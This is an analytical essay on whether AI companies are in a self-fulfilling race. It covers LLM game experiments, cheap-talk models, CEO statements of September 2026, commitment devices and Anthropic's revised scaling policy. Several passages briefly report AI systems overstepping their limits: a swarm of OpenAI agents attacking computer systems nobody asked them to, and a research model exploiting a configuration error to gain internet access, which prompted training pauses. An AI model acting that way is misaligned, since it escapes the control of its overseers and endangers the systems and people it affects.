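GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but played differently from people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the companies and hardly at all to the rival's last move. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the risk cap, which people largely ignored.

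Claude Opus 5 responded to the cap even more sharply, almost always playing unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it raced under the 10% cap and held back under the other two, which matches the simple calculation for players who trust each other. But trust hardly matters when a model plays its own copy, because both sides have the same tendencies, whereas developers with different leaders and beliefs have no guarantee of that.

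Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies with two of the models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with the number of companies. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing unsafe in 33% of its moves in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, it instead played unsafe more often in the lead than in last place.

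Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious type to the most daring raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

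*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on short stories about high-stakes decisions, each structured as a simple game. In 317 stag hunts, two copies of the same model reached the best joint outcome 57% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. More capable models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 31%, compared with 79% for the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

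The models did better in 180 pure coordination games, with an 80% success rate. In these games, the players only have to pick the same option, and neither option is riskier. Some of that success came from the models' tendency to choose whichever option was listed first. In a version that stated the payoffs, shuffling the options cut the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The models could usually coordinate when there was no risk of cooperating alone, which is more evidence that this risk is what makes a stag hunt difficult.

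### From £2 to billions

These experiments are better evidence that real people can fall into a self-fulfilling race than of how likely AI companies are to be in one. Experiments with students can show that identical payoffs can lead to opposite outcomes, but we can't use them to estimate a company's odds of racing, because the odds changed greatly even when the same kind of students played the same game in a different setting. Devetag and Ortmann also complained that experimenters hardly ever base their payoffs on data from the real situations they want to explain.

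The finding that people ignored the difference between a 60% and a 90% cap is probably the least likely to apply to AI companies. Participants had about 20 minutes for the whole experiment and stood to lose a few pounds, so they had little reason to calculate carefully. A company with billions at stake can pay people to do so. However, participants knew the exact cap, while AI companies have to guess at the danger and may prefer a guess that suits their interests.

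Companies also decide through teams, boards and investors. Gill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cooper and Kagel, which found that teams cooperate more than individuals in repeated games. This is mildly encouraging, but the teams in that study were not accountable to shareholders.

The length of the race also matters. Laboratory players often reach the better equilibrium when they have many rounds to experiment and lose little if an attempt fails. In one experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe, the payoffs changed slightly in each of 75 rounds, and by the end about 90% of choices were cooperative, even when cooperating was the riskier option. AI developers also face changing payoffs over many years, but they could lose a great deal from a single failed attempt at restraint.

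The race experiment has two further limits that larger stakes would not fix. First, every participant had a rival, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen unsafe development without one. Some of those choices may not have been defensive, since unsafe development earned more points in every round whatever the other company did. Second, the risk of disaster fell only on the participant who chose unsafe development. A participant who played safe and lost the race kept all the points earned along the way, however reckless the winner had been, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could also destroy the companies that had held back.

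## Can announcements alone break the cycle?

Unlike the players in most of those experiments, the heads of AI companies can talk to each other. On 12 September 2026, four of them said within nine hours that the development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Little obliged them to act on their words, so this was mostly cheap talk. In theory, cheap talk can make a self-fulfilling race much rarer, but the best-known way of doing this requires some developers to sound aggressive, and none of the four did.

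### Why a promise to hold back may mean nothing

Some promises are believable even though nothing enforces them. If a driver on a narrow road signals that she will keep left, the other driver can believe her, because if she meant to keep right she would want him to know that instead. But by Robert Aumann's argument about stag hunts, a developer that intends to build will promise restraint as readily as one that doesn't, so its rivals can't rely on the promise alone.

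Baliga and Sjöström point out that an arms control treaty has the same weakness as a promise if no authority can enforce it. If neither carries any information, fear of dominant types, who would arm whatever the other side does, spreads as before.

### How talk can still help

Baliga and Sjöström argue that developers talk to a rival both to get it to hold back and to learn what it will do so that they can do the same. A dominant type has no use for this information, since it builds anyway. A developer with a very high cost of building has little use for it, because it would build only if it were almost sure that its rival would. Developers in between care most about matching their rival, and they will accept a higher risk of a race to learn what it will do.

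In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, each developer says "Dove", a conciliatory message, or "Hawk", an aggressive one. "Very tough" developers, who have the lowest costs and include all the dominant types, say Dove and then build. "Fairly tough" developers say Hawk. "Normal" developers, who have the highest costs, say Dove and hold back if they hear Dove in return.

| One developer | Rival is very tough (Dove) | Rival is fairly tough (Hawk) | Rival is normal (Dove) |
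|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (Dove) | Both build | Both build | It builds alone |
| Fairly tough (Hawk) | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
| Normal (Dove) | Only its rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |

If both developers say Hawk, both hold back. Only fairly tough developers say Hawk, so each can infer that its rival is not a dominant type and will hold back if the other does. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both expect a race and therefore race.

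The earlier example shows why each type keeps to its message. In it, a lead is worth 0.5 to a developer, being left behind loses it 10, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, developers with costs below 1.46 are very tough (18% of developers), those with costs between 1.46 and 3.13 are fairly tough (21%), and the rest are normal (61%). The table gives each type's expected payoff from each plan.

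| Cost of building | Says Hawk, holds back only if it hears Hawk | Says Dove, always builds | Says Dove, holds back only if it hears Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very tough) | −0.79 | **−0.70** | −2.03 |
| 2 (fairly tough) | **−1.58** | −1.70 | −2.24 |
| 6 (normal) | −4.75 | −5.70 | **−3.07** |

A developer that says Dove and then builds gets a lead over the 61% of rivals that are normal, which is worth 0.30 on average. If it says Hawk instead, it avoids the cost of building whenever it meets another Hawk, which happens 21% of the time. If building costs 1, this saves 0.21 on average, which is less than 0.30, so the developer prefers to pose as a Dove. If building costs 2, it saves 0.42, so the developer prefers to say Hawk. A normal developer says Dove because most of its rivals are also normal, and saying Hawk would start a race with all of them.

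All three do better than they would without talk, when everyone builds and they get −1, −2 and −6.

When a rival says Dove, the chance that it is very tough rises from 18% to 23%, because the fairly tough developers have all said Hawk. But those developers would have passed fear on to the normal ones, so their absence from the group that says Dove stops the fear from spreading. A 23% risk justifies building only at costs up to 2.69, and every normal developer has a cost above 3.13.

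### When dominant types are rare

The exchange works better when there is less to gain from a lead, which also makes dominant types rarer.

| | Lead worth 0.5 | Lead worth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dominant types | 6% | 0.1% |
| Neither builds | 41% | 85% |
| Only one builds | 22% | 11% |
| Both build | 36% | 4% |

Without talk, both developers would build in either case. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race in this equilibrium falls towards zero as the value of a lead does. Developers then gain less by posing as Doves, so fewer do it.

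When only one developer builds, it is a very tough developer that has deceived a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström show that no scheme of messages can prevent this without making the race certain. The very tough developer would have to reveal that it is very tough, which it never wants to do because its rival would then build. Normal developers accept the risk as long as very tough ones are rare enough.

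Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each kind of Dove. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, in which Britain and Germany would both stop building battleships for a year. Baliga and Sjöström treat the offer as sincere, since Britain meant to build only if Germany refused. Germany took a hawkish line, and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it.

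Talk also makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. If everyone ignores the messages, nobody has a reason to choose them carefully, so a race in which messages have no effect is still an equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström also find a second equilibrium with the same three groups, in which the developers avoid building only about half the time, no matter how rare dominant types are.

### Why tough developers can't all say Hawk

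A simpler scheme, in which every tough developer says Hawk and every normal one says Dove, would fail because some tough developers would do better by saying Dove. Suppose that developers with costs below 3.13 say Hawk, and that two Doves hold back but anyone who hears Hawk builds in self-defence. A dominant type with a cost of 0.3 that said Hawk would always face a rival that builds, and would get −0.3. If it said Dove instead, it would gain a lead over the 61% of rivals that are normal and roughly break even.

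Baliga and Sjöström prove that the scheme fails even if normal developers give way to Hawks instead of building. Dominant types will say Hawk only if rivals hold back at least as often when they hear Hawk as when they hear Dove. But then a developer exactly on the border between the two groups, who is supposed to be indifferent between the messages, would strictly prefer to say Hawk, wherever the border is. So when messages divide developers neatly into tough and reluctant, both sides build regardless of what they say.

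### How an outsider can restart the race

Talk can also make matters worse if it comes from someone who gains from the conflict. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add a third party to a version of their game in which some players would never build. This provocateur wants one particular player to build, and both players know this. It can only make a public statement, but unlike the rival, it knows how reluctant that player is to build.

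The provocateur speaks up only when the player would otherwise hold back but could be frightened into building. The rival understands this, so when it hears the provocation, it expects the player to build and builds too, unless it is a type that never builds. The player foresees the rival's reaction and builds out of fear, as the provocateur wanted.

Silence also makes the rival more likely to build. The rival infers from it that the player is not one of those that could be frightened into building, and the players that remain include a larger share that build anyway. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12 and the other numbers stay the same. Without a provocateur, each side builds 20% of the time. With one, the rival builds 83% of the time after a provocation and 52% of the time after silence. Overall, the player builds 70% of the time and its rival 60%.

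Both players would be better off without the provocateur, even if the player it is trying to influence is very aggressive. But neither gains by being the only one to ignore a provocation, because the other will act on it. A campaigner for restraint has no comparable power in this game, because everyone knows that the campaigner would always choose whichever statement calmed the rival most. The players therefore learn nothing from the statement.

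In AI development, the equivalent party would have to profit when a particular developer builds and know that developer's intentions better than the developer's rivals do. A major investor or supplier might fit, although the model assumes this party knows the developer's preferences perfectly.

### Talk in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people trust unenforced promises more than Aumann's argument implies. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had people play a stag hunt with and without announcing their plans first. Without announcements, players almost always settled on the worse equilibrium. When both players could announce their plans, nearly all pairs reached the better one. Announcements from only one player helped less.

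The evidence partly supports Aumann's point. Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), studied communication in games where players want their partner to cooperate whatever they do themselves, and in games where that preference depends on their own choice. Communication helped in both, but less in the first kind, which Aumann had warned about.

Timing also matters. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness found that messages worked well when players sent them before choosing an action, and less well when they had already chosen in private. A company that calls for restraint after ordering its data centres is closer to the second case.

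The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, so they had no reason to fear a dominant type. The experiments are therefore relevant to Aumann's objection but don't test whether developers could reach Baliga and Sjöström's more complicated equilibrium.

### Nine hours in September

The September exchange began at 10 a.m. Eastern time, when Amodei published an essay on his website. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

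*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

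He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
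3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down directly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes this criticism, noting that Anthropic had committed only to being watched, while any real slowdown depended on others. According to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026), Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

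In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, all four executives sent the message Dove, which both normal and very tough developers send. Their statements were also vaguer than the model's messages, because holding back has one definite meaning in the model. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and nobody named a date or a limit that a rival could match.

China was a further obstacle. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump's statement resembles a provocation, but he was speaking for a country that is a player in the larger race, not as an outsider with inside knowledge of one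 company.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies nevertheless signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it was voluntary. It too was therefore cheap talk, except that breaking it could damage a company's reputation.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI did stop some training, but its reasons had little to do with what its rivals said. Before September, it had already paused part of its training for two weeks, and in August its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) traces these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

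A second pause, in OpenAI's frontier training, began about eight days after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

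After the September statements, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases are weak evidence about the statements' effect, because the companies may have done much of the work on the models earlier. A change in what the companies were training would be stronger evidence.

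Anthropic made the clearest change of that kind. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

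Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

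The delay did not depend on what rivals did, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In a simple stag hunt, a developer that expected its rivals to race would not delay. Anthropic may have thought that the security work was worth the time whatever its rivals did, or that it could wait six weeks without losing its place. In either case, the delay would be more a decision about its own risks than a response to the September replies.

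The exchange also failed to give the companies the knowledge of each other's plans that talk is supposed to provide. In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company added that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground.

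Amodei had also come to want more than voluntary agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The companies' behaviour therefore changed somewhat, but there is no good evidence that the September statements caused a joint slowdown. That doesn't show that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because talk can also fail in a stag hunt if nobody believes it, nobody has said what holding back means, or another rival hasn't taken part.

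### Were the statements good for business?

Many people suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's first essay appeared. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News. Warnings about a product's enormous power may also help to advertise the product. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules that they could afford to follow and smaller competitors could not.

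Berkowitz suggests the industry also had a political motive, because putting safety first in public may have been its only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a mandatory pause.

Some evidence points the other way. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, while this debate was public and most people were already wary of the industry. Commercial and safety motives can also coexist, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would both protect Anthropic's position and reduce the danger.

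Whether sounding conciliatory brought its own rewards matters more to the race than whether the executives were sincere. Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium works only because fairly tough developers are willing to say Hawk. In the example where a lead is worth 0.5, they gain at most 0.26 by saying Hawk instead of Dove. If investors, voters or regulators reward saying Dove by more than that, every developer will say it, the message will carry no information, and the race will be as certain as it was without talk. In September 2026, an executive who openly promised to race would have faced an alarmed public and a Congress eager to impose bans. Four Dove messages in one day therefore revealed little about which developers would hold back.

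Sacks had proposed a better test on the evening of 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay partly meets it, because six weeks of lost pretraining are harder to fake than an essay. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day it announced the delay, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward such delays, a developer that intends to race could also delay briefly without losing their support.

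## What can one developer achieve by binding itself?

Rivals doubt a developer's promise of restraint because the developer stays free to break it. The developer can reduce that doubt by giving up some of its freedom. Someone deciding alone can ignore an extra option, but in a game the option can hurt a player because rivals respond to what the player might do with it. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player can therefore gain by limiting its own options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. Most of Schelling's examples are about standing firm, but the same logic applies to restraint.

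### How one promise can end a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's example, a lead is worth 0.5, being left behind loses a developer 10, and costs of building range evenly from 0 to 8. Without talk, everyone builds. Suppose one of the two developers can first bind itself, publicly and irrevocably, to hold back. Its rival then cannot be left behind, so it builds only if it is a dominant type, which has a 6% chance. The bound developer loses about 0.6 on average, while in a race it would lose its full cost of building. Any developer with a cost above 0.625, which is 92% of them, therefore does better by binding itself.

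| | Both developers can talk | One developer can bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 41% | 86% |
| Only one builds | 22% | 6% |
| Both build | 36% | 8% |

The promise works this well only if rivals believe it. If they see a 10% chance that the developer will build after all, the 18% of rivals with costs up to 1.45 build in self-defence, and a developer that keeps its word loses 1.8 on average. If they see a 37% chance, half of them build and the average loss rises to 5. A developer with a cost of 4 would then have done better to race.

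The rival must also want to match restraint, as it does in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each side wants to hold back if the other builds, so the useful commitment is to build. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the standard example: the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If AI developers thought they were playing chicken, better commitment devices could start a new race to commit to building first.

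Competition in AI may have elements of each game. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A firm waiting for a rival to deploy first might go ahead if that rival promised to delay.

When firms hurry only because they fear being beaten, one firm holding back can slow both. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a preliminary model in which two firms' systems become better and safer the longer they work on them, and the first to release takes 70% of the market. Each firm tries to release just before the other, so both release at time 0.38, although a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40. Qi shows that both firms can wait until 2.40 if they credibly promise to do so, and that firms ignore promises that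 aren't credible.

Qi's equations also imply that one firm's credible promise to wait would be enough to prevent a rush. If one firm can't release before 2.40, its rival has no reason to rush and does best by releasing just before then. The bound firm gets only 30% of the market but earns 0.21, compared with 0.15 when both rush. Its rival earns 0.50. A firm that simply let its rival go first at 0.38 would also earn 0.21, so the main effect of the promise is to give the rival time to finish its system properly.

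### When rivals see a blurred picture

In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even tiny errors in what rivals see can destroy the value of moving first. Suppose a developer would gain 5 from a lead, so building is its best response whatever its rival does. The rival has the original stag hunt payoffs. If they choose at the same time, both build and each gets −4. If the developer chooses first and the rival sees its choice perfectly, the rival copies it. Building then gives the developer −4 and holding back gives it 0, so it holds back.

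Now suppose the rival relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If the rival is certain that the first developer will hold back, it dismisses any report of building as an error. The first developer can then gain 1 by building, so holding back for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is for both to build, as it would be if the rival saw nothing.

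Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that another equilibrium, in which the players randomize, comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. In this example, the first developer builds about 0.6% of the time, and the rival builds in response to about one in five reports that the first developer has built. That is enough to deter cheating, and both developers end up very near 0. They also proposed a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium, which selects this one when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found that first movers largely kept their advantage when observation was only slightly noisy.

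The damage is milder in a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if neither developer can see what the other does. If the second developer could observe the first perfectly, the first could bring about that outcome by holding back. With small observation errors, a race becomes possible again, because a rival convinced that the first developer is racing will dismiss a report of restraint. Publishing a promise helps because rivals can read it, but they may still be unable to see clearly whether the developer is keeping it.

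### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Real companies choose how fast to develop AGI as well as whether to develop it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In their model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

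A simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 1 to a firm if the system is safe, and that a catastrophe is worth −9 to every firm. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. The chance that its system causes a catastrophe is proportional to the square root of the fraction of its budget that it spends on speed. That chance is 20% for a firm that spends its whole budget on speed and 10% for a firm that spends a quarter.

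| Number of firms | Part of each budget spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Value of finishing first | Value if a rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 9.1% | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 35% | 11.8% | −0.18 | −1.06 |
| 5 | 48% | 13.8% | −0.38 | −1.24 |
| 10 | 58% | 15.3% | −0.53 | −1.37 |

With three or more firms, each would rather nobody finished than finish first itself, but it would much rather finish first than have a rival do so. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains the paper's result in the same way, saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's model also depends on the comparison between first and second place.

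Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors should slow down in response. In the simpler model, suppose one of two firms visibly cuts its spending on speed from 21% of its budget to 12%. Its rival is now more likely to finish first, so the safety of its own system matters more to it, and its best response is to cut its spending on speed to 15%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 9.1% to 7.4%.

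The committed firm's expected payoff rises from −0.36 to −0.25. Its rival, which gave up less, does even better at −0.16. But if the rival doesn't notice the cut and stays at 21%, the committed firm's payoff falls to −0.40.

One firm achieves less in a crowded industry. If one of five firms makes the same proportional cut, from 48% to 28%, the others go only from 48% to 43%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 13.8% to 12.7%. Even these figures overstate the case for restraint, because the simpler model doesn't count delay as a loss.

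In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, commitment devices improve welfare only in some environments. In the same model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, since each firm has more to spend on safety. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety first could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would have much the same role as a firm that had bound itself.

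### Paying to be believed

Restraint can also reassure a rival by showing what a developer wants. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Kydd argued that a state that seeks only security can prove it by taking steps that would require a greedy state to give up too much.

Suppose an honest developer has a cost of building of 4 and faces a rival that will hold back if it is reassured. If the rival believes the honest developer, they avoid a race, which is worth 4 to the honest developer. A developer that plans to build anyway would gain only a lead from being believed, and that lead is worth 0.5 in the stag hunt. If accepting a delay would lower the payoff of either type of developer by 1, only the honest one would accept it, so the rival can trust a developer that does.

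But if a lead is worth 5, a deceiver gains more from being believed than the honest developer does, so it will accept any delay that the honest one would. Making a sacrifice that is equally large for both therefore doesn't show that a developer is honest. A developer can still show this by agreeing to a penalty that applies only if it builds, provided the penalty is greater than 5.

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines this problem for countries, specifically how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It divides costly signals into four kinds and adds "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action very difficult or impossible. The examples in the table adapt these mechanisms to an AI company.

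| Mechanism | What the developer gives up | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Something it loses only if it breaks its promise | A contract to forfeit money if it trains a larger model |
| Sunk costs | Something it loses now, whatever it does later | Delaying a training run |
| Installment costs | Something it loses over time, whatever it does later | Irrevocable yearly funding for an outside safety institute |
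| Reducible costs | Something it loses now but can partly recover | A deposit that it gets back if it keeps its word |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The option itself | Selling the computers that it would need |

Most of these signals have two weaknesses. First, AI might give a country so much power that today's sacrifices would look trivial, so an aggressive government could make them, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. Second, intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people find that they like having power, so a signal that accurately reflects what a government wants now can still be a poor guide to what it will want later.

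Both difficulties apply to companies, whose leaders change and which may stand to gain enormously from AGI. They are less serious when a rival isn't sure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the other side would abuse one, because the rival then needs only enough reassurance to change its decision. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that signals that change later incentives are more promising than signals that only convey information, but harder to arrange.

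Public promises are the easiest way for a government to bind itself, since breaking them damages its reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained by it. A company has a similar problem with its shareholders, who may be glad when it abandons a promise that was holding it back.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself was a pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level for which it didn't have the safeguards ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

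The promise always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

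Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy, and that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Rivals could see the pledge, but little besides Anthropic's reputation held the company to it.

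Anthropic made the change mainly because of the fear at the centre of a self-fulfilling race. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the pledge without having tested whether its rivals would follow a pause.

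Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. One company alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Williams and Freund write that a company required to pause at a threshold also has an incentive to decide that it hasn't reached it.

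Karnofsky goes further than the official explanation. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks it implausible that other developers would match a slowdown. He also expects that if one company paused alone while the evidence of danger was still unclear, it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. If he is right about the other developers, a stronger pledge would have left Anthropic behind without slowing anyone else.

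Qi calls the revision direct confirmation that voluntary commitments unravel under competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* provides some support, reporting an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But Karnofsky says he saw the revision mainly as a way to correct design flaws. The promise also had an escape clause and no outside enforcer, so it was never the credible commitment that Qi's model requires, and its failure is little evidence of what a stronger one would achieve.

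Anthropic lost some trust by withdrawing the pledge. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let the promise appear more binding than it was. This makes its newer promises harder to believe. There is little sign of a financial cost, and Anthropic's record stock market listing came nine months later.

Rivals responded to the original policy, at least by publishing frameworks of their own. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Governments also persuaded 16 companies to promise such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Publishing a framework also demands little of a company until it has to delay something as a result. Anthropic never had to pause under its pledge, so it is unknown whether a rival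 would have paused too.

Imitation can also weaken commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to loosen their own commitments, without adding the detailed public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy includes three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

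- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

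The first promise will rarely apply while the leading American developers are only a few months apart. The second is more useful in a stag hunt, because it gives rivals some assurance that Anthropic will respond to their restraint with its own. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and warns that it often won't have enough information to tell. The promise also takes effect only after every relevant competitor has acted, so if all developers made only this promise, none would have to go first.

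OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept similar freedom. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

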